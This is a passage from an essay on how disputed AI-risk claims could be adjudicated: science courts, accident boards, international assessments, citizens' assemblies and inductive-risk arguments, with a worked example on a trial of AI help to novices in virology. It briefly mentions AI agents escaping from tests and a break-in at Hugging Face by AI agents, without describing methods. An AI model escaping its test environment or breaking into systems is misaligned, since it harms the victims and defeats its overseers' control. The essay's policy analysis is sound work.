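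Many critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics. Casper argued that choosing which questions matter is itself political. He also thought that removing moral and political considerations would remove what made the questions important. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk later made a similar criticism in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) and called the original design fairly elitist.

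Mazur called the objection a red herring and cited his own trials. In one, at Syracuse University, he refereed a dispute about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines endanger health. Two scientists who believed so, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and most of their opponents found it much improved. The two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Marino seems to have continued to support the idea, since the bibliography in *The Science Court* (Cavicchi, 1993) lists his 1985 article "We Need a Science Court".

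Mazur stopped before any hearing because he thought he had shown that a referee could isolate the factual questions. His trial is good evidence that opponents can agree on the wording of a factual question, but weaker evidence against Casper, whose complaint was about who chooses the questions. Letting each side add its own questions to the list, as Mazur let Becker and Marino do, would answer part of that complaint.

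Other critics attacked the choice of judges. Dorothy Nelkin argued that nobody could find judges without a predisposition, and Richard Talbott argued that anyone competent to understand a dispute would already have firm views on it. Kantrowitz chose judges from neighbouring fields for this reason, though such judges may miss a subtle technical trick. His approach could still work quite well for AI, where the specialists form a small community and many have ties to the developers. A statistician who normally reviews drug trials could spot a badly designed test of an AI model without having worked on such models.

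The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer called adversarial hearings "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because they are designed to be fair and the advocates are trying to win. Kantrowitz answered that an opponent has the best motive to expose a weakness. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 lends him some support, since OpenAI's commercial interest led it to find weaknesses in the official harness, but OpenAI also had the staff and money to look for them. A science court would have to pay for the poorer side's experts as well, or the hearing would favour whoever could afford more tests.

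The harshest critics accused Kantrowitz of bringing authoritarianism into science. The biologist Barry Commoner saw an "ominous" threat to free discussion, and others invoked Orwell's *1984*. They feared that researchers with minority views would lose their funding and that readers would ignore the qualifications in a ruling. Kantrowitz's court could not silence anyone, because its statements were only advice. The fear about lost qualifications is more realistic, since a headline writer can easily turn "the evidence does not show a large effect" into "scientists find no effect".

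Mazur eventually suggested dropping the judges. He had watched Kantrowitz run similar hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the leaked chemicals at Love Canal, in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. In all the trials, the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and the available data could not resolve the disagreements that remained. Judges would only have confirmed this, so Mazur thought a referee who helped the two sides write down where they agreed would be enough.

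But the participants in these university seminars had little to lose by conceding a point. A campaigner, or a developer with a launch at stake, might contest a claim that the evidence had settled. Without judges, genuine and manufactured disputes would look the same in the published list.

### Accident investigators

Aviation has a fact-finding system that companies cannot opt out of. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and determines their probable cause, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates the airlines. International rules state that the only objective of such investigations is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The manufacturer and the airline supply technical staff to help, but the board alone decides the cause.

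Unlike a science court, the board recommends changes, which the regulator must respond to but may refuse. The board separates fact-finding from punishment and from the power to give orders, while Kantrowitz also wanted to separate it from advice. Recommendations are natural after a crash, since an investigator who has found a cracked part can hardly avoid suggesting that airlines inspect the same part on other planes.

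This model would help with a problem in California's suit against OpenAI, which relies heavily on incidents the company itself disclosed. American law bars the safety board's conclusions from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. If a similar body had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's engineers might have had less reason to worry about what they told it. Victims and prosecutors could still sue, but they would need other evidence to prove their case.

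Accident investigation only begins after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one that knows its agents have escaped from a test. An AI accident board would need a law requiring developers to report such incidents. The board also could not decide in advance whether a new model is dangerous, which is the kind of question Kantrowitz had in mind.

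### International scientific assessments

Scientific assessments, which review and summarise existing research for governments, come closer to following Kantrowitz's ban on recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways of managing the risks, but does not recommend policies.

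The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads a team of independent writers, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations (UN) nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on the drafts, but the writers have the final say on the content. They deal with dissent mainly by saying in the text where experts disagree and describing the competing views.

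Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, than over the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. That approval makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later, but it also gives every government a chance to soften them. Bengio's team avoids that bargaining, but governments can more easily ignore its findings.

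The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments more influence over who writes its reports. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposes members based on expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 over US objections.

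The panel's annual summary must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The co-chairs also meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. The panel's forty experts come from many countries and are unlikely to agree on how dangerous AI is, so its value will depend largely on how candidly it reports their disagreements.

Neither assessment has opposing advocates, cross-examination or the power to make a company hand over its records. They are well suited to summarising a large published literature but much less useful for a dispute about one unreleased model.

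### A biology claim before the court

Suppose a science court had to consider the claim that AI models give novices real help in making a biological weapon. The best public evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless.

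The court would first have to narrow the claim to a question of fact, such as whether access to the leading models of mid-2025 made novices more likely to complete this laboratory work than internet access alone did.

Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

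The advocates would probably accept all these facts, since they disagree about what the facts imply. The advocate who thinks the models help would point out that the trial was too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This advocate would add that 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

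Under cross-examination, the advocate would have to admit that the difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant only when the researchers left out participants who had missed too many sessions. The opposing advocate would add that heavier users of the models did no better at that task, that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and that both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The first advocate could reply that the participants received only four hours of training in using AI, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

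The judges might be a statistician from medicine, a plant biologist and a specialist in laboratory teaching. They would also want to ask about funding. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

After the hearing, the court could issue a statement like this one.

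| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Both sides accept | In the trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. |
| Both sides accept | The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result says nothing about how well those safeguards work. |
| Disputed: "The models made no difference" | The evidence does not establish this. The results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. |
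| Disputed: "The models greatly increased success" | The evidence does not establish this either. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggests a 1.4-fold increase on a typical task, but the true effect could be zero. |
| Disputed: "The models helped novices get further" | This is probably true. The estimated probability of a benefit is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. |
| No finding possible | Whether newer models, or people with more practice at using them, would do better. |
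| No finding possible | Whether a novice could complete a whole project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. |

This statement is more useful than either "AI helps terrorists" or "AI is no better than Google", but it would not settle whether the models give *real* help. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful. OpenAI's High threshold for biology also uses the word "meaningful", so the court could report a 1.4-fold increase without being able to say whether it crosses the threshold. The court would also have to leave open whether anyone should release such a model, and with what safeguards.

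The trial also shows the danger of holding a hearing without enough data. Before the results came in, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A court relying on their testimony would have concluded that the models more than double a novice's chances. Mazur wanted the judges to say whether further research could settle a question. In this case it probably could, since a larger or longer trial with current models would reduce the uncertainty considerably.

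Such a trial takes time. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and participants could use it only for the last two weeks. A regulator deciding about a new model in late 2026 would have had the court's careful statement about earlier models, and would still have had to choose how much risk to accept.

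## The case for judgement by members of the public

A science court could estimate how much an AI model helps a novice build a virus, but it could not decide how much help is too much. The people who would fall ill if someone misused the model have a strong claim to help decide, because they never agreed to the risk and gain much less from the model than the executives who accept that risk for them. Advocates of public judgement therefore want ordinary people to help choose which questions testers ask, which harms count and how much risk is tolerable.

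Elections give people some of this power, but only crudely. A voter who wants stricter rules on AI may prefer the other party on taxes, and has little reason to spend a week studying model evaluations when one vote will hardly affect the result. A mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population, avoids both problems by studying one subject and reporting its judgement. Its members serve only once, so a developer cannot tempt them with repeat business as it might tempt an auditor.

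Distrust of developers is another reason to involve the public. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities. About nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so the figures are rough, but the gap is wide. A company's verdict on its own model, however careful, will not settle a dispute for people who distrust the company. The survey is weaker evidence that people want to judge such claims themselves. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% did not know.

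### Studying the wrong question

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, set out how affected people could take part in risk analysis. American agencies usually left describing a risk until last, when somebody summarised the scientists' finished work for the decision-maker. The committee argued that even an accurate summary is of little use if the scientists studied the wrong question, so it wanted agencies to get "the right science" as well as accurate science.

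The US government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste might leak from underground repositories, most recently at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many technical experts came to see the site as potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced, and more research on leaks could not resolve two of the objections. Some Nevadans objected that their region had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear tests. The other objection was that no one had made a convincing case that the country needed a permanent repository yet, since regulators considered surface storage safe for decades.

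In East Liverpool, Ohio, neighbours of a planned waste incinerator worried about accidents during start-up and on the roads, and analysts eventually added both to their studies. The neighbours also feared that by the time the incinerator was ready for a trial burn, its owners would have invested so much that the government could hardly refuse permission. AI developers' tests raise a similar concern, because a company that has trained an expensive model and promised it to customers has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable.

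The committee's remedy was an analytic-deliberative process. Analysis uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, and in deliberation people discuss the evidence, their values and what they still need to know. Affected people first help define the problem, then analysts investigate it and report back to the group, which may raise new questions. For example, evaluators might plan to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network. A nurse in the group might ask how long the hospital could treat patients without its records, and the evaluators could then measure how much of the system an attacker could disable.

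In *Understanding Risk*, the National Academies committee pointed out that scientists deliberate too, such as when they review each other's papers. The public had long trusted experts on the safety of aircraft and medicines, and the committee reserved its most demanding procedures for the few important decisions in which people distrust the experts or disagree about what is fair. It also admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that success had no clear definition. Its case that experts can study the wrong question is therefore stronger than its evidence that deliberation reliably fixes the problem.

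### Checking the evidence and choosing the research

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), the philosophers of science Funtowicz and Ravetz give the public a role in checking the evidence. They classify problems by how uncertain the system is and how much is at stake in the decision. When both are low, applied science is enough. When either is moderate, the decision also needs professional judgement, such as a surgeon's. When either is high, they call the problem "post-normal" and think the usual methods fail. They argue that an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue should then help judge the quality of the scientific evidence.

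Disputes about advanced AI fit this description well. After a break-in by AI agents, an extended peer community might include the victim's security staff, who could compare the developer's report with their own records. But almost everyone has a stake in general-purpose AI, so the definition does not help choose among several billion peers. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, called the extended peer community an "essentially political" idea whose legitimacy still needed to be established.

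In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls science well-ordered if its research priorities match those that ideal deliberators representing the range of views in society would choose. The deliberators start from their own preferences, learn what each line of research might achieve, and hear what other people need, which leaves them with what Kitcher calls "tutored" preferences. They try to agree on priorities and vote if they cannot, and experts estimate which projects would serve those priorities best. The deliberators also set moral limits on how researchers work and consider how society should apply the results.

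Kitcher's ideal is a standard for criticising the priorities that scientists and their funders already have. He did not want the public to vote on research grants, an approach he dismissed as "vulgar democracy". Suppose most evaluators test models for biological weapons and rogue behaviour, while informed citizens would also want tests of tutoring programs and hiring tools. By Kitcher's standard, AI evaluation would be badly ordered even if every test were sound. Nobody can observe what ideal deliberators would choose, but a mini-public can provide some evidence because its members are real people who have had time to learn.

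### How a mini-public works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed one common type, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question competing experts and then retake the survey. A citizens' assembly usually takes longer and ends with recommendations that the members write together.

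The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. Demoscan, an association that specialises in selection by lot, worked with researchers from the University of Geneva to design and run the discussions.

| Step | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The assembly considered AI in general and chose five issues within it | EPFL chose the subject, members chose the issues |
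| Selection | A letter went to 7,000 random addresses; 734 people replied, 177 of them could attend, and a weighted lottery picked 40 | The Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses, the organisers ran the lottery |
| Briefing | Experts and two members of parliament gave talks | The organisers |
| Questioning | Members questioned the experts after their talks | Members chose the questions, the organisers chose the experts |
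| Small groups | Members reduced eight groups of issues to five and set objectives for each | Members, with Demoscan's facilitators |
| Vote and report | Members voted on proposals and edited the wording together on a large screen | Members |

The organisers largely determined what members knew before discussion began, though members controlled most of what happened after that. The lottery also could not make the group fully representative, because it could only choose among volunteers. People who placed themselves on the political right made up 11.2% of survey respondents but only 6.8% of volunteers, and the weighted draw raised their share to 8.1%. People with degrees made up 44.0% of respondents and 49.2% of volunteers, but the draw overcorrected and reduced their share of the final group to 37.5%.

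### What deliberative exercises on AI have found

Few exercises have dealt with the risks of advanced AI or the oversight of developers, and many have been about products. Meta sponsored a forum on chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL, which houses Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Non-users were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that such gaps generally narrowed after discussion, as each side moved towards the other. In 2026 the lab asked 319 Americans about wearable AI devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

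The Swiss assembly came closer to the question of who should judge AI. Its 20 proposals included a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical criteria. In their opening statement, members also asked for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. They wanted this tighter oversight even though, in an exit survey completed by 39 of the 40, they reported on average that they had come to view AI more favourably, a statistically significant change.

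It is unclear from the members' accounts why their views changed. They may have learned that some of their fears were unfounded, or they may have been responding to a friendly host. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise the assembly, gave the introductory talk and spoke again at the hearings the next day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the earlier survey, so the members might have favoured EPFL anyway. They also rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, an institution that could benefit from the recommendations should not supply the main expert.

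Snohomish County, in the American state of Washington, asked residents whether and how its government should use AI. Twenty-nine residents considered the question over three weekends in the spring of 2026, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Barrett and Greene report that the organiser, Civic Genius, had posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people who might not have a permanent address.

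The residents made 35 recommendations. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026), they wanted the county to try new systems in pilot projects and expand them only after a successful evaluation. They also wanted regular checks for errors, bias and security flaws. The public can make this kind of judgement well, because the residents did not need to know how to test a system for bias to decide that the county should not use an untested one.

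In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger forum, on AI agents, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to ask for approval before completing an action. Participants thus specified what would make a risk tolerable to them, which is more useful to a regulator than a simple yes or no.

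Discussion does not always change people's opinions. In December 2024 vTaiwan, a project that consults the Taiwanese public on digital policy, held a workshop on AI regulation and recorded participants' opinions on five statements before and after discussion. Only 30% changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). *DeliberationBench* reports that deliberation can reduce polarisation on complex policies, but not on issues that have become symbols of identity. Attitudes to AI regulation may be easier to change now than they will be if the subject becomes a matter of party loyalty.

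None of these exercises asked people to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release. There is reasonable evidence that citizens can set conditions for the use of AI, but little that bears directly on the hardest disputes between developers and their critics.

### Collins and Evans, and the sheep farmers

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that everyone should be able to take part in the political phase of a decision about technology, but that only people with relevant expertise should take part in the technical phase. They argue that scholars who had rightly criticised the authority of scientists could no longer say where public participation should stop. Citizens may reasonably reject a risk even if every expert considers it small, but voting does not change the size of the risk.

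METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's survey. A unanimous vote for the survey by forty people chosen by lot would not have improved it.

The usual reply is that experts sometimes get the facts wrong and ordinary people correct them. The best-known example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. The British government banned the sale of sheep from the affected area and expected the ban to last about three weeks, because its scientists had assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as clay soils do. But the soil of the hills is acid and peaty, so grass kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012.

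The farmers corrected the scientists on other matters, though they did not discover the error about the soil. To test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots with different amounts of the mineral. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for much the reason the farmers had given. Wynne found that the farmers lost much of their trust in the scientists because of such mistakes and the scientists' misplaced certainty.

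Collins and Evans draw a different conclusion from this case. In their view, the farmers were experts on hill sheep, and the scientists were wrong to ignore them for lacking formal qualifications. The example therefore supports admitting experts without credentials to the technical phase, but not everyone. Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted what the question was. Someone must decide what the issue is before anyone can say who has relevant expertise, and experts often make that choice without noticing.

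Both points seem right, and they call for different procedures. People with the farmers' kind of knowledge about AI might include teachers who see what students do with chatbots, or technicians who repair hospital systems after an attack. A lottery is a poor way to find them, because a group of 40 might not include any, and one who was chosen might be unable to persuade the others. Evaluators should seek them out as witnesses or advisers and listen to them even if they have no scientific qualifications. A lottery is more suitable for choosing who decides which harms matter and how much risk to accept, since nobody's job gives them a special right to answer those questions for everyone else.

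Technical questions cannot be fully separated from value judgements. Experts must decide how much evidence to require before they accept a finding, and the right amount depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be (the problem of inductive risk). A mini-public could tell them which mistake it considers worse, but it should not change their results.

### Framing by the organisers

Anyone who chooses the question can influence the answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that participants in a deliberative poll judge a limited set of options. The result describes what the public would think under conditions that the organisers choose.

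*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites some evidence that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing. But participants who can recognise a slanted argument may still fail to notice that a question has been left out. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the forum's two guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Civil-society groups and academics vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, which is a useful safeguard, but both questions assume that companies will sell agents. Participants might have reached other conclusions if the companies had asked what evidence of safety they should produce before selling one.

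Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members add questions and call their own witnesses, and by having opposing groups write the briefing together. They could also run two groups at once with different briefings. If both groups reached the same conclusion, it would be hard for critics to blame the framing. A disagreement would show the sponsor how much the briefing mattered.

A control group shows whether opinions would have changed without the deliberation, perhaps because of the news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in October 2025 on the contents of Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. Stanford compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. Even with a perfectly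 random sample of 52 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so only a large shift in the Colorado group would mean much.

### Whether opinions last and sponsors listen

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) followed more than 500 American voters who had spent a weekend discussing national issues. A year later, their voting still differed from that of a control group. This is some evidence against another criticism, that participants return to their old views when they go home. However, the study concerned American politics rather than AI, and a difference in voting does not show that people kept every opinion they had formed.

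If members' new views fade over time, that matters less when the aim is to advise on a decision than when it is to educate the public. A court does not reopen a verdict because a juror later has doubts. But AI changes quickly, so an old judgement may be out of date even if every member still agrees with it. A new group could review the question every year or two, or whenever models reach a capability that the first group had not considered.

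A more damaging objection is that sponsors can ignore the result. The EPFL AI Center calls the Swiss proposals a "working basis" for further discussion, and Snohomish councillors said only that they would consider adopting the residents' recommendations. In its account of the forum on agents, Meta praises public consultation but does not commit to any particular change. After a three-month panel, about 150 EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI among the topics. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

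The real negotiations over Colorado's AI law took place outside Stanford's poll, in a working group of experts from industry, civil rights and privacy that the governor assembled the same month. Mondaq's *Colorado Working Group Agree On Fix For Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the group met behind closed doors and agreed on a new plan in March 2026. Kris Rose, who worked on governance at Meta, saw the same problem inside the industry, recalling in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that organisations regarded many early consultations on AI as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from their main decisions.

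Sponsors can give a mini-public's recommendations a serious response. Irish voters legalised same-sex marriage and abortion in referendums after mini-publics had recommended the changes. A developer or regulator could promise beforehand to answer every recommendation in public by a fixed date and explain any refusal. The people legally responsible for the final decision would still make it, but they would find it harder to quietly ignore a recommendation they disliked.

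*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 Americans chosen at random to serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions, the documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Only companies that adopted one of the three could win the relevant federal contracts. However, experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, so the companies would help brief the people who judged their work.

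The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity to set the pace of AI development, independently of developers and national governments. This independence would make it harder for either group to influence the assembly. But at least some governments would have to agree to enforce its decisions, because they have the power to make companies obey.

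Cost and speed are further obstacles. The National Academies committee acknowledged legitimate concerns about whether its approach was practical, and no country could convene an assembly for every new model. An assembly would be better used to help set thresholds in advance. Its members could discuss how much help with a biological weapon is "meaningful", or how much protection the public needs from a model with critical hacking abilities. Evaluators could then apply the answers to many models, and a developer would find it harder to relax a threshold that its latest model was about to cross.

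### Evidence the public cannot see

Citizens cannot easily judge a risk if the evidence is secret. In 2026 an American executive order, since analysed by the Federation of American Scientists, set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. A small group of national security officials will decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define. Companies also have trade secrets, and outside evaluators who see them must follow redaction rules.

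Security officials could vet a few members of an assembly and show them the evidence. But vetting would make the group less representative, and the vetted members could not explain their reasons to the others. An independent evaluator could instead give every member a summary, although members would have to trust the evaluator to include the facts that mattered.

Citizens could also make a conditional judgement, such as that only vetted customers should be able to use a model if it enables one amateur to do what now requires a skilled team. They would not need to see the attack code to decide this. Experts with access to the classified results would then determine whether the model met the condition. The public would set the limit, but it would still depend on those experts to test the model properly and report the result honestly.

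## Can findings of fact be kept apart from value judgements?

The public can supply the values by setting a limit, and experts can supply the facts by reporting whether a model has crossed it. A science court depends on the same division. Many philosophers of science think this division breaks down when the evidence is uncertain and a mistake would hurt somebody. In their view, an evaluator who reports that a model has not crossed a threshold has already decided, perhaps without noticing, how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

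### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner agreed that scientists make value judgements, but he thought the usual arguments for this were weak. People pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, or that scientists are human and have preferences. Defenders of value-free science could answer that the choice of a problem comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their preferences out of their results. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist. It runs as follows:

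1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. As Douglas (2009) puts it, there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
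5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner wrote that we would demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

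Statistical conventions can hide the choice. If a treatment has no effect, a researcher who uses the 5% significance level will still report one about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook that said there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. The trial of novices in a virology laboratory also relied on such conventions, which statisticians did not choose with the risks of biological weapons in mind.

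The argument does not justify wishful thinking, because values affect how much evidence a scientist should demand but are not evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, stresses that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument. She also accepts that scientists can ignore the consequences of error when they are almost certain, or when nothing outside their research depends on the answer.

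### The arithmetic of a verdict

Suppose an evaluator has to say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the probability that it has, given the evidence, is *p*. A false alarm does harm *F*, which might include a delayed launch and unnecessary safeguards, and a missed danger does harm *M*. A correct verdict does no harm.

If the evaluator declares the threshold crossed, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the evaluator declares it not crossed, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Declaring it crossed is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which happens when

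*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set *F* to 1. The table shows the results for a probability of 5%.

| Cost of a missed danger | Cut-off | Expected cost of "crossed" | Expected cost of "not crossed" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | Not crossed |
| 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Not crossed |
| 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Crossed |

Two honest adjudicators can agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about whether to clear the model. If one thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad, the first will clear the model and the second will not. A newspaper would probably report that experts disagree about what the model can do.

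More testing could still lead them to agree, because they disagree only when the probability is between 1% and 10%. To raise it from 5% to 10%, they would need a new result about twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. To lower it to 1%, they would need a result about five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. But they can't learn how bad a missed danger would be by testing the model.

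The formula also shows why it matters who sets the cut-off. A company that would bear all the losses from a false alarm, but only part of the losses from a disaster, would choose a higher cut-off than the public would.

### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

An evaluator could keep value judgements out of a finding by reporting only the 5%, without drawing a conclusion from it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

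His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis that it is safe once and for all must therefore get it wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would not help, since the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can make the right decision.

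Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. It also did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

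Rudner's objection matters less when the estimated probability is roughly right, since neither adjudicator would change their verdict if the true figure were 4% or 6%. The objection matters much more if the true figure could be 0.5% or 20%. Jeffrey's advice therefore works best for something like vaccine batches, where a manufacturer has tested thousands of similar cases, and less well for a new kind of AI model.

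### The same rat livers, read three times

Douglas thinks reporting a probability comes too late, because scientists have already made risky choices in producing it. Her main example is a cancer study that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the liver results from the female rats.

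Pathologists classified the same liver slides three times and got different results. Robert Squire re-examined them for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and a team of seven did so for the paper industry in 1990. The team used a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, but its members still disagreed and had to vote. Maine then relaxed its limit on dioxin.

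A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, so regulators may protect the public too little. One who calls them all cancerous will make the opposite mistake, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose. That could not fully work here, because the pathologists could see the liver damage caused by the two higher doses, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups.

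The researchers then had to interpret the counts. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study was too small to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so it could not show who was right. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

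Someone who receives only the final probability cannot weigh these choices, because they are already built into the number. Douglas concludes that the scientists who make these choices have to consider the consequences of being wrong. Her example shows how much room there was for values to affect the pathologists' judgements, but it does not prove that values caused their disagreement, since experts can also read a blurred slide differently for reasons unrelated to ethics.

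### Betz's reply: hedge until the finding is safe

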